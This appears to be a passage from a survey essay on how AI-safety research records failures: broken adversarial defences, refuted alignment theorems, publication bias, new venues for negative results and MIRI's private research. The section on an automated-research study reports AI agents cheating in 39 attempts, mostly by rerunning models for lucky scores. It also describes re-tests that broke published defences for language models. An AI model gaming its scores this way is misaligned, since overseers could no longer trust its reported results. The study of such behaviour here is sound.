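The survey has a list of inactive agendas called the Graveyard, but not all of them failed. Most of the entries in the previous edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), are teams or organisations. They include the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, and David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge, although the same edition lists his laboratory at Mila, in Montreal, as active. A group can close or move even when its ideas are sound, and people can keep working on an idea after it has failed.

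In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee gave a personal view that the institute's research push of 2020 and 2021, an ambitious project involving many people, "resulted in (essentially) nothing", though the employee still thought it had been the right bet. A tally could count this as one failure or as dozens, depending on how many ideas the team tried, which the employee did not specify.

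Even a reliable failure rate would not show whether different safeguards fail together. Suppose three safeguards each fail one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail at once in one case in 1,000, but if the same conditions defeat all of them, all three fail in one case in ten. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares the failure modes of alignment techniques and tentatively concludes that many are shared. The comparison is theoretical, so it doesn't include a count of observed failures either.

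### Re-tests of machine-learning defences

The best counts come from a neighbouring field. Machine-learning researchers have published many defences, which are meant to keep a system reliable when someone deliberately manipulates its input. Three teams later tested groups of these defences again:

- Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*
- Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*
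- Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*

| Re-test | Tested | Failed | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues | 9 | 6 fully, 1 partly | Defences accepted at one 2018 conference that claimed to withstand a fully informed attacker but had no mathematical proof |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 13 | 13 | Recent papers from three leading conferences, covering a range of approaches |
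| Nasr and colleagues | 12 | 12 | Recent defences for language models, covering a range of approaches |

Of the 34 defences, 32 (94%) failed at least partly. In the 2025 re-test, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported failure rates near zero.

The 94% can't be generalised to all defences, because two of the teams picked their cases to illustrate a variety of approaches. Only the 2018 team tried to cover every defence of one kind from one conference. It found that seven of the nine failed (78%), but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. A defence counted as failed if it worked much less well than its paper had claimed, so it might still be partly useful by making an attack take more time or resources.

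Nicholas Carlini worked on all three re-tests, so a small group of specialists produced most of this evidence. Navaie argues that mainstream AI researchers have little incentive to break published results, so findings that pass a cursory review "often ossify into the literature". A defence that nobody has re-tested may therefore be no better than the ones that failed.

Re-tests can also miss failures. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) builds on this line of work, but examines what a defence is allowed to read while researchers score it. The attack, prompts, defence and judge stayed the same, yet the defence's benefit was statistically significant in three of four cases or in none, depending only on which text filled one internal slot. A stronger attack would not have revealed this problem, so the three re-tests would probably have missed it.

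These figures show that claims tested only by the people who made them can fail very often when skilled outsiders retest them. The figures don't carry over to alignment theory, where a theorem can be correct and still not apply to real systems.

### The record of the theoretical proposals

The table lists eleven theoretical claims about shutdown, debate, natural latents and the dangers of capable agents. "Narrowed" means a claim turned out to hold only under stricter conditions, or to support weaker conclusions than people had drawn from it.

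| Claim | First stated | Status in late 2026 | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference fully solves the shutdown problem | 2010 | Refuted | 2015 |
| A robot unsure of its goal will accept shutdown | 2016 | Narrowed | 2016–2025 |
| Coherence theorems force capable agents to maximize utility | Before 2018 | Narrowed | 2018–2023 |
| Debate lets a weak judge check extremely long arguments | 2018 | Narrowed, then partly repaired | 2020; 2023 and 2025 |
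| Power-seeking theorems predict how trained AI will behave | 2021 | Narrowed | 2024 |
| Doubly-efficient debate works for arguments short enough to write out | 2023 | Standing | – |
| Thornley's shutdown theorem supports predictions of catastrophe | 2024 | Narrowed | 2026 |
| Prover-estimator debate works for stable arguments | June 2025 | Repaired | July 2026 |
| Resampling conserves redundancy, measured by KL divergence | August 2025 | Refuted | October 2025 |
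| A stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one | August 2025 | Repaired | August 2026 |
| Nayebi's reward scheme makes an agent corrigible for a single round | 2025 | Standing | – |

The failure rate in this table depends heavily on what counts as failure. Counting only the two refuted claims, the rate is 18% of the eleven. Adding the five narrowed claims raises it to 64%. Adding the two claims whose first published proofs were wrong raises it to 82%, although both turned out to be true.

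None of these percentages estimates how often alignment proposals fail. Well-known claims attract critics, and claims that nobody criticized are less likely to appear in a history like this one. Ideas that their inventors dropped before writing them up are missing. Two of the rows are also connected, because the flaw in the resampling theorem broke the first proof about deterministic latents.

The two claims that still stand date from 2023 and 2025. They may last, or critics may not have got to them yet. It took five years for anyone to show in print that utility indifference fails, and people were still finding new limits on the off-switch theorem eight years after it was published. The two recent claims also include restrictions that earlier claims lacked, so critics have less to object to.

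ARC's contest for eliciting latent knowledge is the closest alignment theory has to a full count of failed proposals, because ARC published the number of entries. None of the 197 proposals solved the problem in the worst case, though ARC thought 32 of them good enough for a prize.

### The arithmetic of selective reporting

Suppose researchers try 100 ideas and 50 fail. If they publish 20% of the failures (10 papers) and 80% of the successes (40 papers), failures make up 10 of the 50 published papers, or 20%, although half of the ideas failed.

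In general, if a fraction *f* of ideas fail, and researchers publish a fraction *p* of the failures and *q* of the successes, the share of failures in the published record is

*fp* / (*fp* + (1 − *f*)*q*)

Only the ratio of *q* to *p* matters. If researchers published 10% of failures and 40% of successes, the record would be half as long, but failures would still make up 20% of it. A reader who knows the ratio can also work backwards to the true failure rate. If failures are 20% of the record, the true rate is 50% when successes are four times as likely to appear, and 71% when they are ten times as likely.

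In clinical trials, Hopewell and colleagues found that the odds of publication were about four times as high for positive results, which made them only about 1.8 times as likely to be published as negative ones. Nobody has measured this ratio for alignment, and in theoretical work failures could even be more likely to be published than successes. A counterexample to a famous theorem is worth a paper, but few people would write one to report that they had checked the theorem and found it correct. If half of all proposals failed, and researchers published 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, failures would make up 80% of the published record. If those publication rates were reversed, failures would make up 20%.

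### A study that logged every attempt

Researchers can avoid this problem by recording every attempt before anyone knows the result. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, came close to doing this because its researchers were AI agents whose work a computer could log.

For each of ten alignment failures, such as deception or giving in to a user's mistaken opinion, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a training method, train a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, and receive a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method had closed. It combined several tests, and a method had to improve the results on all of them to score above zero. An automatic check disqualified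 methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

Before training began, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method and the reasons for trying it. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't revise it after seeing the result, which made every attempt pre-registered. The agents produced 1,601 of these papers, and Chen and colleagues plotted the score of every proposed method in order, marking the disqualified ones.

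The study therefore supplies a true denominator for this kind of research, but not a total number of failures in the main runs. It does give counts for three side experiments:

| Side experiment | Methods proposed or submitted | Scored | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving resistance to jailbreaks on one test at a time | 1,188 | 453 | 405 |
| Ten failures at once, 32-billion-parameter model | 341 | 340 | 267 |
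| Ten failures at once, 72-billion-parameter model | Not given | 227 | 137 |

In the first experiment, 11% of the scored methods failed a check. But 66% of the proposed methods either failed one or never received a score, perhaps in part because a monitor rejected code that broke the rules. In the other two experiments, 21% and 40% of the scored methods failed. Most of these failed methods had made models safer mainly by making them refuse too many harmless requests.

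The checks are also easy to pass. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues took the best method from each of three teams and ran it on three tests that the team had not been working on. On average, the models were almost exactly as safe as before training. By that standard, all three methods failed, even though 89% of the scored methods had passed the checks.

A method at the bottom of the range could improve its score and still do harm. One method for reducing deception scored just above zero, but in longer simulated conversations the model trained with it was rated 8.1, compared with 7.5 for the untrained model, on a scale where 10 is the worst.

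The number of different ideas among the 1,601 methods is also debatable. Nearly all (98%) of the methods for stopping a model from giving in to users trained the model on its own better answers, and 95% of those for reducing power-seeking taught the model to prefer one answer over another. Counting every variation as a new proposal gives the failure rate a large denominator, but a flaw in a shared approach could make more than a hundred methods fail at once.

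With the full record, readers can correct for luck. The winning method for each alignment failure was the best of roughly 150, and the best of many noisy scores usually overstates how good the method is. If 150 useless methods differed only by random error, the top score would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues point out this bias and also tested the top methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten failures.

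Some agents tried to exploit the same bias. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had rerun the same model hoping to get a better score by chance. One such run reached the top three. A human researcher who repeats an experiment until it works and reports only the last run gets the same advantage, but readers of the paper would have no log to check.

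Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety also submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented every idea. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. This record of failed human proposals is unusually complete, but the test was harsh because the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

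Sharing results may help. When the agents working on sycophancy could no longer read each other's results, their best method closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. However, Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and repeated runs of the same version differed by more than these 6.2 percentage points.

Another version of the paper has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to failures that people already know how to measure. Because of that limit, the method can't yet produce a failure rate for alignment theory. Benchmarks can score a training method in under an hour, but none can score a new theorem about debate or a new definition of corrigibility.

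### How other sciences cite failed findings

A published refutation helps only the readers who hear about it. Psychologists and economists have studied how often readers do, using large projects that repeated published experiments to check their results.

In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy compared citations of papers tested in three replication projects, which covered leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate were cited more than papers that replicated, and the gap didn't close after the failures became public. Only 12% of the later citations of papers that failed to replicate acknowledged the failure. They suggest that reviewers may apply lower standards to results they find interesting, which would help explain how surprising but fragile findings get published and become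 popular.

In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, von Hippel (2022) followed 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other researchers tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5% to 9% compared with a successful one, too little to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited the original studies also cited the replication attempt.

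The 12% covers only citations of papers that failed to replicate, while the 3% covers citations of all 98 articles, including those that replicated. Writers have less reason to mention a replication that changed nothing. Both figures suggest that most readers of the later literature would not learn that a finding had failed.

Alignment theory might do better. A valid counterexample settles the matter, while a failed replication can be disputed because the second experiment may have been the faulty one. The field is also small, and the people who find a flaw often know the people who made the claim. But a correction in a comment thread, like the one for the resampling theorem, is easy to miss and awkward to cite.

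### Eight recent works and the limits they mention

No study has measured how alignment papers cite refuted or narrowed results. Eight works from 2025 and 2026 that draw on debate, corrigibility or the general impossibility theorems give a first impression. They are a convenience sample, chosen because they discuss these results directly, so their writers had more reason than most to know the results' limits. The relevant limits are that neither side in a debate may be able to find a hidden error, that the early solutions for corrigibility did not meet all the requirements, and that the impossibility theorems concern worst cases or arbitrary programs.

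| Work | What it draws on | Mentions the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues, May 2025 | Debate | Yes, as a named assumption |
| Nayebi on corrigibility, 2025 | The 2015 shutdown requirements | Yes, and proves a further limit |
| Arb Research, December 2025 | Debate | No, in its short description |
| Agarwal, 2026 | Rice's theorem and the hardness of checking neural networks | Partly |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026 | Debate | Yes, but does not test it |
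| Guan and Hou, June 2026 | Prover-estimator debate | Yes, and proposes later tests |
| Dutt and colleagues, July 2026 | The hardness of filtering | Partly |
| Großmann, November 2026 | Several impossibility results | Partly |

Four of the eight mention the limitation clearly, three mention it in part, and one omits it. The one that omits it, a survey by Arb Research, says debate relies on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones "in the limit". This is close to the original 2018 claim, although the survey appeared about five years after Barnes and Christiano described hidden errors and about two years after the first major repair. However, the description is only a couple of sentences long, and it also says that the benefits it lists are probably not sufficient for safety.

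The three partial cases all concern impossibility theorems, while four of the five works on debate and corrigibility were clear. This might mean that people are more careful about the limits of a safety method than about the limits of a discouraging theorem. But eight works are too few to establish this, and several of the people who wrote about debate were building on their own or their colleagues' research.

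Großmann's paper, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, qualifies its claim of unsolvability only in the body, so someone who reads just the title and abstract will miss the qualifications. The abstract states that where people can specify a concrete notion of alignment, "it is not solvable". The body makes a weaker claim, that reliable guarantees are generally infeasible across open-ended conditions, and accepts that narrow problems may be solvable. It also acknowledges that the theorems by Agarwal and Yao are worst-case results.

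His description of Agarwal's second theorem is more accurate than Agarwal's own. He writes that "finite observations" cannot generally certify alignment over unlimited inputs, which is roughly what the proof supports, since it covers only verifiers that work by testing. But he omits Agarwal's remark that the undecidability result does not strictly apply to today's language models.

Citations of a theorem about safety filters vary in the same way. Ball and colleagues proved that one can construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Großmann correctly describes this as a result about specially constructed models. Dutt and colleagues note in their abstract that filtering can be hard "in the worst case", but later present ordinary jailbreaks as the same problem appearing in practice. A filter that misses a disguised request may just be a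 poor filter. The theorem concerns prompts that no efficient filter could recognize, and existing jailbreaks don't show that such prompts are common.

An overstatement can also pass from one paper to the next. Agarwal's claim that every non-trivial alignment property is hard to check is broader than the 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that it relies on. Großmann correctly cites Katz and colleagues for "simple properties", but soon afterwards says that Agarwal "shows" the broader claim. A reader who follows the citation to Agarwal will find a theorem with a proof, and would have to compare it with the 2017 paper to notice the overstatement.

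## Forums, conferences and journals

People expect referees to check citations against the theorems they cite, but much of alignment theory first appears in venues without referees. Venue also affects what a researcher gains by finding a mistake. A researcher can post a refutation beneath a forum post the same day, but may struggle to publish a refutation of a conference paper at all.

### The Alignment Forum and LessWrong

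The AI Alignment Forum opened as a beta in July 2018 and launched officially that October, replacing a smaller forum from about 2015, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on it. The LessWrong team that built the site, including Habryka and Pace, wrote in *Introducing the AI Alignment Forum (FAQ)* that they wanted a single online hub for alignment researchers. They added that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but that the internet had made a forum more attractive.

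The main advantage of forums is speed. *Proceedings of ILIAD*, a 2025 post by the organisers of an alignment conference, points out that forum comments arrive within hours or days, while journal reviews take months. The commenters are also the people most interested in the work, so an editor doesn't have to guess who they are. Authors can update a post whenever they learn something new.

During the beta, a few administrators decided who could post and comment on the Alignment Forum. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where a much larger group of readers can reply. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and votes from people whose past contributions were well received count for more. A post can have a separate score on each site. For example, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a 2025 essay by evhub, has 416 points on LessWrong, 137 on the Alignment Forum and 100 comments.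 A high score shows that readers valued a post, but they may have voted without checking its proofs.

LessWrong also holds a yearly review, in which members nominate posts from the previous year, review them and vote on which have held up best. The delay gives errors time to surface, and authors have some reason to write posts that will last. The essay by evhub already displays a prediction-market estimate of a 25% chance that it will reach the top fifty for 2025. The review picks out the best posts but does not label the ones that failed. A post with a refuted theorem will probably just get few votes, which doesn't warn a reader who finds it through a search.

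The forums work well when somebody cares enough to check a result. Readers refuted the resampling theorem within eight weeks, beneath the post that announced it. Researchers also use them to describe failures they might never turn into papers. Barnes and Christiano posted a problem with debate that they could not solve, and Matolcsi wrote up the obstacles he saw in ARC's agenda. None of them had to persuade a reviewer that a failure was novel or important.

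The same informality makes the record unreliable. Posts have no fixed version for others to cite, and their authors decide whether to add a warning when a post turns out to be wrong. The founders of the Alignment Journal call forum feedback "extremely uneven and illegible", and say that only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. Even the resampling theorem might have gone unrefuted for much longer if two readers had not chosen to work through it for practice. Universities seldom reward this reviewing because they treat it as informal.

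### Machine-learning conferences

Machine learning researchers prefer conferences to journals. Conferences give volunteer reviewers a few weeks to judge each batch of papers and tell them to consider novelty, significance and soundness. Those qualities are hard to judge, and Karl, Kemeter and colleagues argue in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) that reviewers use better benchmark scores as a substitute.

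Karl and colleagues call a result negative when an experiment fails to show that a method predicts significantly better than existing ones. Researchers can publish evidence against an established method more easily than evidence that their own idea didn't work. This encourages them to choose safe projects and to abandon ideas that fall short of the best score, so other groups may spend money repeating the same failures. A better score isn't a reliable sign of progress either. Karl and colleagues cite an analysis of machine-learning competitions in which some winning margins were smaller than the random variation in the evaluation.

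Karl and colleagues propose a two-stage review in which reviewers first judge the idea and the experimental plan without seeing any results, then check the results later. One objection is that a method may have failed because of a bug or poor tuning rather than a bad idea, a doubt that also applies to the prover-estimator experiment. They reply that a success may also come from lucky tuning or a convenient choice of data, and that reviewers have to check for such problems in either case. They admit that conferences had rejected some of their papers for uncompetitive results, but say the proposal is not a vendetta.

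Their argument concerns experiments, and theoretical papers have no benchmark score to improve. Conferences accept some alignment theory, including work that narrows earlier claims. AAAI published the version of the off-switch game in which a robot can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational human. Small workshops are more open to such work, and one on negative results in language processing invites papers on theoretical as well as practical failures. But a workshop paper usually helps a researcher's career less than a conference paper does, and the founders of the Alignment Journal say that workshops filter poorly for quality.

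### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, point out that the largest conferences generally have no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper after acceptance, and no procedure for attaching a correction. These conferences also cannot make authors withdraw a paper.

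One of their examples concerns a formula that alignment researchers have used. Suppose a model writes *n* answers to a question and a second model picks the best. A 2020 paper from OpenAI gave an exact formula for how far this shifts the distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence:

ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

The formula is only an upper bound. With 16 answers, it gives about 1.84, but if the model always writes the same answer, choosing among 16 copies changes nothing and the true divergence is zero. Other researchers had already used the formula to study what happens when a system is optimized too hard for an imperfect reward. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct values would change those findings.

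Another of their examples is a deflationary result about the prediction, made in several papers including one in *Nature*, that AI models would degrade rapidly as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. The prediction assumed that developers would discard all their older data each time they trained a new model. When critics let real and synthetic data accumulate instead, they found little or no degradation. Schaeffer and colleagues want the broader name because the original experiments were reproducible, so a track limited to failed reproductions would not have covered the problem.

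Under their proposal, reviewers would ask whether a critique is correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticized researchers could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper, since readers often miss critiques published elsewhere. In one case they cite, a critique in the online journal *Distill* had received only 2% as many citations as the paper it discussed. This is weak evidence at best, because a short commentary would attract fewer citations even if everyone had read it.

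Refutations can also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a critique of an image-recognition defence in which the critics later found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. They acknowledge that much of their evidence for the track is anecdotal, and several of their examples are critiques written by members of their own team. The significance test would also limit the track's use for alignment, because reviewers would weigh how influential the criticized work is. A refutation of a little-read preprint, such as Yao's argument that safe networks have zero volume, would have a poor chance of acceptance.

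NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, accepted the proposal for its 2025 position-paper track. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026) cites it. As of early December 2026, no major conference appears to have created the proposed track. NeurIPS made two smaller changes for its 2026 meeting, which begins on 6 December.

NeurIPS has an experimental track for reproducibility studies. In its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, it welcomes failures to reproduce a result as well as confirmations. A study must first pass review at the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it is not included in the NeurIPS proceedings. It must also examine work published since 2025 in a top machine-learning conference or journal, which rules out refutations of most forum posts and of older papers.

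NeurIPS also broadened its datasets track to cover evaluation in general. In the new call, the organizers invite negative results and critical analyses, and state that papers need not outperform earlier work. Accepted papers appear in the main proceedings. A study showing that a safety benchmark doesn't measure what people think it measures would fit well, but someone with a counterexample to a theorem about debate would have to submit it to the main track and persuade the reviewers there that it was interesting enough.

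### What researchers fear

A call for papers that invites negative results helps only if researchers are willing to submit them. The journal publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers about null results, or studies that do not find the effect they tested for. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports that 82% thought journals were less likely to accept such work. The survey covers science in general, not alignment, and a theorist's counterexample is not a null result in this sense.

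A group of 1,489 respondents had null results and considered it important to share them, but had never tried. Their most common concerns were practical:

| Concern | Share |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept null results | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to choose | 52% |
| Not having known that journals publish null results | 37% |
| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive to share | 32% |
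| A worse reputation among peers | 21% |
| Embarrassment or a sense of failure | 16% |
| Damage to their career | 13% |

Researchers who had submitted or published null results reported better experiences than these fears would suggest. Of 2,119 who had submitted a paper based mainly on null results, 58% said a journal had accepted their most recent one. Among 1,228 who had published such work, 20% reported a bad consequence and 6% reported harm to their careers.

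These figures probably make publishing null results look easier than it is. Researchers tend to submit the results they think journals might accept, and some acceptances came only after many attempts. A medical researcher in Denmark described trying 12 journals over more than two years. An American physicist, whose paper appeared in a fourth-choice journal, said that colleagues still describe the disproved idea as "plausible but untested". The survey also has no comparable acceptance rate for positive results.

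Fear of embarrassment was much less common than doubt about finding a journal. If the same is true in alignment, a journal that openly asks for negative results could remove one of the main obstacles to publishing them. It would do less to get those results cited, because citations depend on readers.

### The ILIAD proceedings

The first attempt at such a venue in alignment grew out of ILIAD, a conference on mathematical alignment research that drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. Its organisers wanted to connect academics with forum researchers. Some academics thought forum researchers were sloppy and ignored earlier literature, while some forum researchers thought academics were slow, reluctant to criticize misleading work in public, and unable to give up on failed approaches. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints.

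The first issue of the proceedings had nine papers and took more than eight months. The organisers randomly assigned each submitter two other papers to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. Standards varied, and the work fell on organisers who had other priorities.

For the second issue, tied to the ODYSSEY conference in August 2025, the organisers aimed to finish reviewing within two months and offered reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer per paper could earn another $100 by writing a public summary of the paper, including its weaknesses and its relation to earlier work.

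These summaries are probably the most useful innovation for deflationary results, because readers learn a theorem's limits on the day it appears. One ODYSSEY paper proposed a version of ARC's no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. Its anonymous reviewer called the supporting mathematics "a fairly straightforward extension of known results" but still useful. In another paper, Abram Demski proved that, under certain conditions, agents that follow a particular decision theory would not want to modify themselves. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the theorems depended on strong assumptions and explained which kinds of agents the framework suited.

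The proceedings did not claim exclusive rights, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere. That made it easier to take part, but a paper could exist in several versions, with the reviewer's caveats attached to only one.

### The Alignment Journal

Some of the same people later founded *The Alignment Journal*. They first announced it while it was still taking shape, then published their plans in stages and invited selected papers. On 22 October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal that anyone could submit. A group of donors interested in AI safety pays for the first year.

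The Alignment Journal welcomes negative results, and its editors write in the scope statement that they "would like more of them". The statement lists four kinds, ranging from impossibility theorems to failed attempts at formalization. The journal also requires authors to present serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract. Großmann's paper on the unsolvability of alignment makes a stronger claim in its abstract than in its body, so it would have to change to meet that rule.

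However, the journal wants only negative results whose main claim would still matter if any specific model, dataset or benchmark were removed. Editors will reject without review most reports of what researchers found inside a model, and most papers that attack defences without engaging with theory. Guan and Hou's test of prover-estimator debate might qualify because it examines a theoretical claim. DeepMind's finding that a simple probe outperformed sparse autoencoders might be rejected, although it changed a whole team's direction.

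The founders had earlier seemed less concerned about publication bias. When a reader of the first announcement asked whether the journal would accept papers on the basis of their experimental design, an editor replied that foundational work would probably be less vulnerable to publication bias than experimental psychology or economics. The editor compared the idea to pre-registering papers in numerical mathematics, but was willing to hear evidence that publication bias was a serious problem in alignment. According to another reply, the journal had no plans yet to publish replications because its founders wanted to start with a narrow, theoretical scope.

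These comments are consistent with the scope statement. Theory may well be less affected by this bias, and the journal now specifically invites failed attempts at formalization, which might otherwise go unreported. But there is still a gap for replications. The journal could publish an experiment that supports a theory, while a team that later repeated it and got a different result might have to publish elsewhere unless it could present that result as a refutation.

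Paying reviewers should help with the uneven scrutiny on the forums. The founders' example of a pay scale, which they expected to adjust, has four parts:

- $100 plus $20 for each page of the paper
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the public summary

An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early and followed by the summary, would earn $1,500. This scale could undervalue refutations. A reviewer would earn a basic fee of $140 for a two-page counterexample, even though checking it might mean working through the 30-page paper it refutes. The founders say that editors may adjust the fee for difficulty, which could solve this. Some reviewers, including most government employees, can't take the money themselves but can direct it to a charity.

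Under the founders' published plans, only accepted papers get a public summary. If reviewers find a fatal error, the journal removes the paper from its list without explanation. The flawed version stays online because the journal requires every submission to be available as a preprint. Reviewers may post their own comments, but then the correction again depends on a volunteer. Authors can also withdraw an accepted paper if they cannot agree with the reviewers on the summary, which gives reviewers a reason to soften it. At ODYSSEY there was very little conflict over the wording.

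Another difficulty is that the field is small, so the people best able to judge a refutation may have written the work it refutes. One senior editor, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, co-wrote the off-switch game, and the advisers include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate. Encouragingly, all three have published limits on their own proposals. The advisers do not normally handle papers, and one of them can serve as an ombudsman for complaints about editors.

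After submissions opened, the Alignment Journal homepage listed four papers under review and no published ones. Two have discouraging findings. One identifies conditions under which training an AI to approximately match human values would still allow a catastrophic outcome. The other, *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, surveys the limitations of more than 20 proposals for controlling superintelligent AI, including debate and shutdown buttons. The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. It is too early to tell whether the journal will publish refutations or attract many of them, but the shortage suggests that reviewers will be harder to find than papers.

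### Does preregistration make sense for theorems?

Preregistration would reveal failures that researchers never submit to journals, because they describe each study publicly before they know how it will turn out. Aaron Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* proposes such a database, ideally linked to a journal that promises to publish the outcome whatever it is.

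Scher himself doubted that the full scheme was worth doing. A failed experiment is almost no evidence against a method if the team was incompetent, so someone qualified would have to vet each entry, and their time might be better spent on other work. The database would miss private work, such as company research never approved for release. Some entries might reveal dangerous information, and leaving them out could create gaps that show others where to look.

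Preregistration has not become common elsewhere in machine learning. Karl and colleagues attribute this partly to the field's speed and need for flexibility. *On the Abolition of the "ICSE Paper"* (2026) proposes a more radical version for software engineering, in which a conference would first accept a study's protocol and any team could then carry it out. If several teams got conflicting results, that would show how robust the finding was.

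Half of the usual case for preregistration doesn't apply to theorems. An experimenter who tries 20 analyses and reports the best one may be reporting a coincidence, but a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it. Theorists also can't set out their method in advance, because they often discover the right definitions while trying to prove something.

A public list of conjectures, with the date someone began work on each, would show how many attempts produced no result and when a researcher had proved something weaker than the original goal. Alignment researchers already do this occasionally. Wentworth and Lorell offered a bounty on a precise statement about natural latents, so readers could see when a claimed proof failed and when a later theorem established the result.

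Preregistration would be most useful to theorists when they test a conjecture by computer. Before searching for counterexamples, a researcher could record which cases the search will cover, how large a violation must be to count, and how to tell a real violation from rounding error. A rule written beforehand, such as recomputing every violation with exact arithmetic, might have shown that the resampling theorem was false before Wentworth and Lorell posted it.

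## What laboratories and research institutes disclose

A journal can publish only the failures that somebody submits, and an institute or a company often decides what its researchers may submit. Outsiders can't count the results an organisation withholds, so they have to rely on its statements and on the accounts of people who worked there. Nearly all of those people had something at stake, such as a budget, a reputation or a rival research programme.

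### MIRI's private research

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. The year before, MIRI had started a new programme to find ways to build AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the usual training of neural networks.

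Soares feared that insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought it very hard to predict which ones would. Researchers had told him that they thought more freely in private, where they didn't have to worry about whether an idea was dangerous while they were still developing it. He also expected faster progress if nobody spent time explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders. The policy also covered failures, although hiding them was not among his reasons for it.

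He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from other scientists, and leave donors less able to judge whether its work deserved support. MIRI could accept these drawbacks partly because it had just had a good year financially. He wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but the announcement was also meant to recruit software engineers, which gave him a reason to sound hopeful.

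Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main focus. He couldn't tell whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

MIRI depended on donors and spent just over $7.4 million that year, so the admission could have cost it donations. But it had already received about $6.4 million in support and had decided not to hold a fundraiser that winter, which made it easier to be candid.

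Soares described the failed approach only in general terms and did not say what the researchers had tried or where it failed. As a result, nobody outside MIRI could work out which of his three explanations was right, and another group could spend years repeating the same attempt. By contrast, Harwood and Gillen could refute the resampling theorem because its proof was public.

MIRI changed course again in 2024. According to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its new top priority was public communication and policy, because its leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. The newsletter added that MIRI was still supporting various technical research programmes. That August, Abram Demski (2024) reported in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute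 had eliminated its Agent Foundations team, which studied the mathematics of goal-directed systems. Demski had been out of work for a little over a month and was seeking funding, so he had reason to present his research well but little reason to misreport the closure.

MIRI attributed the 2024 change to a shortage of time, not to a refutation. The failure Soares reported in 2020 concerned the programme begun in 2017, not the older mathematical work. Many people seem to have missed the distinction. A commenter on Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) recalled that when MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many concluded that any approach like agent foundations was doomed. The announcements gave so little detail that people could easily infer more than MIRI had said.

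During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the employee who said that the institute's 2020–2021 push had produced essentially nothing also defended its Agent Foundations team. The employee called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The admission is stronger evidence than the praise, because only the praise helped the fundraiser.

### What companies let their researchers publish

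Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Some of the most specific testimony about these reasons comes from the comments on *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), a long critique by Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI.

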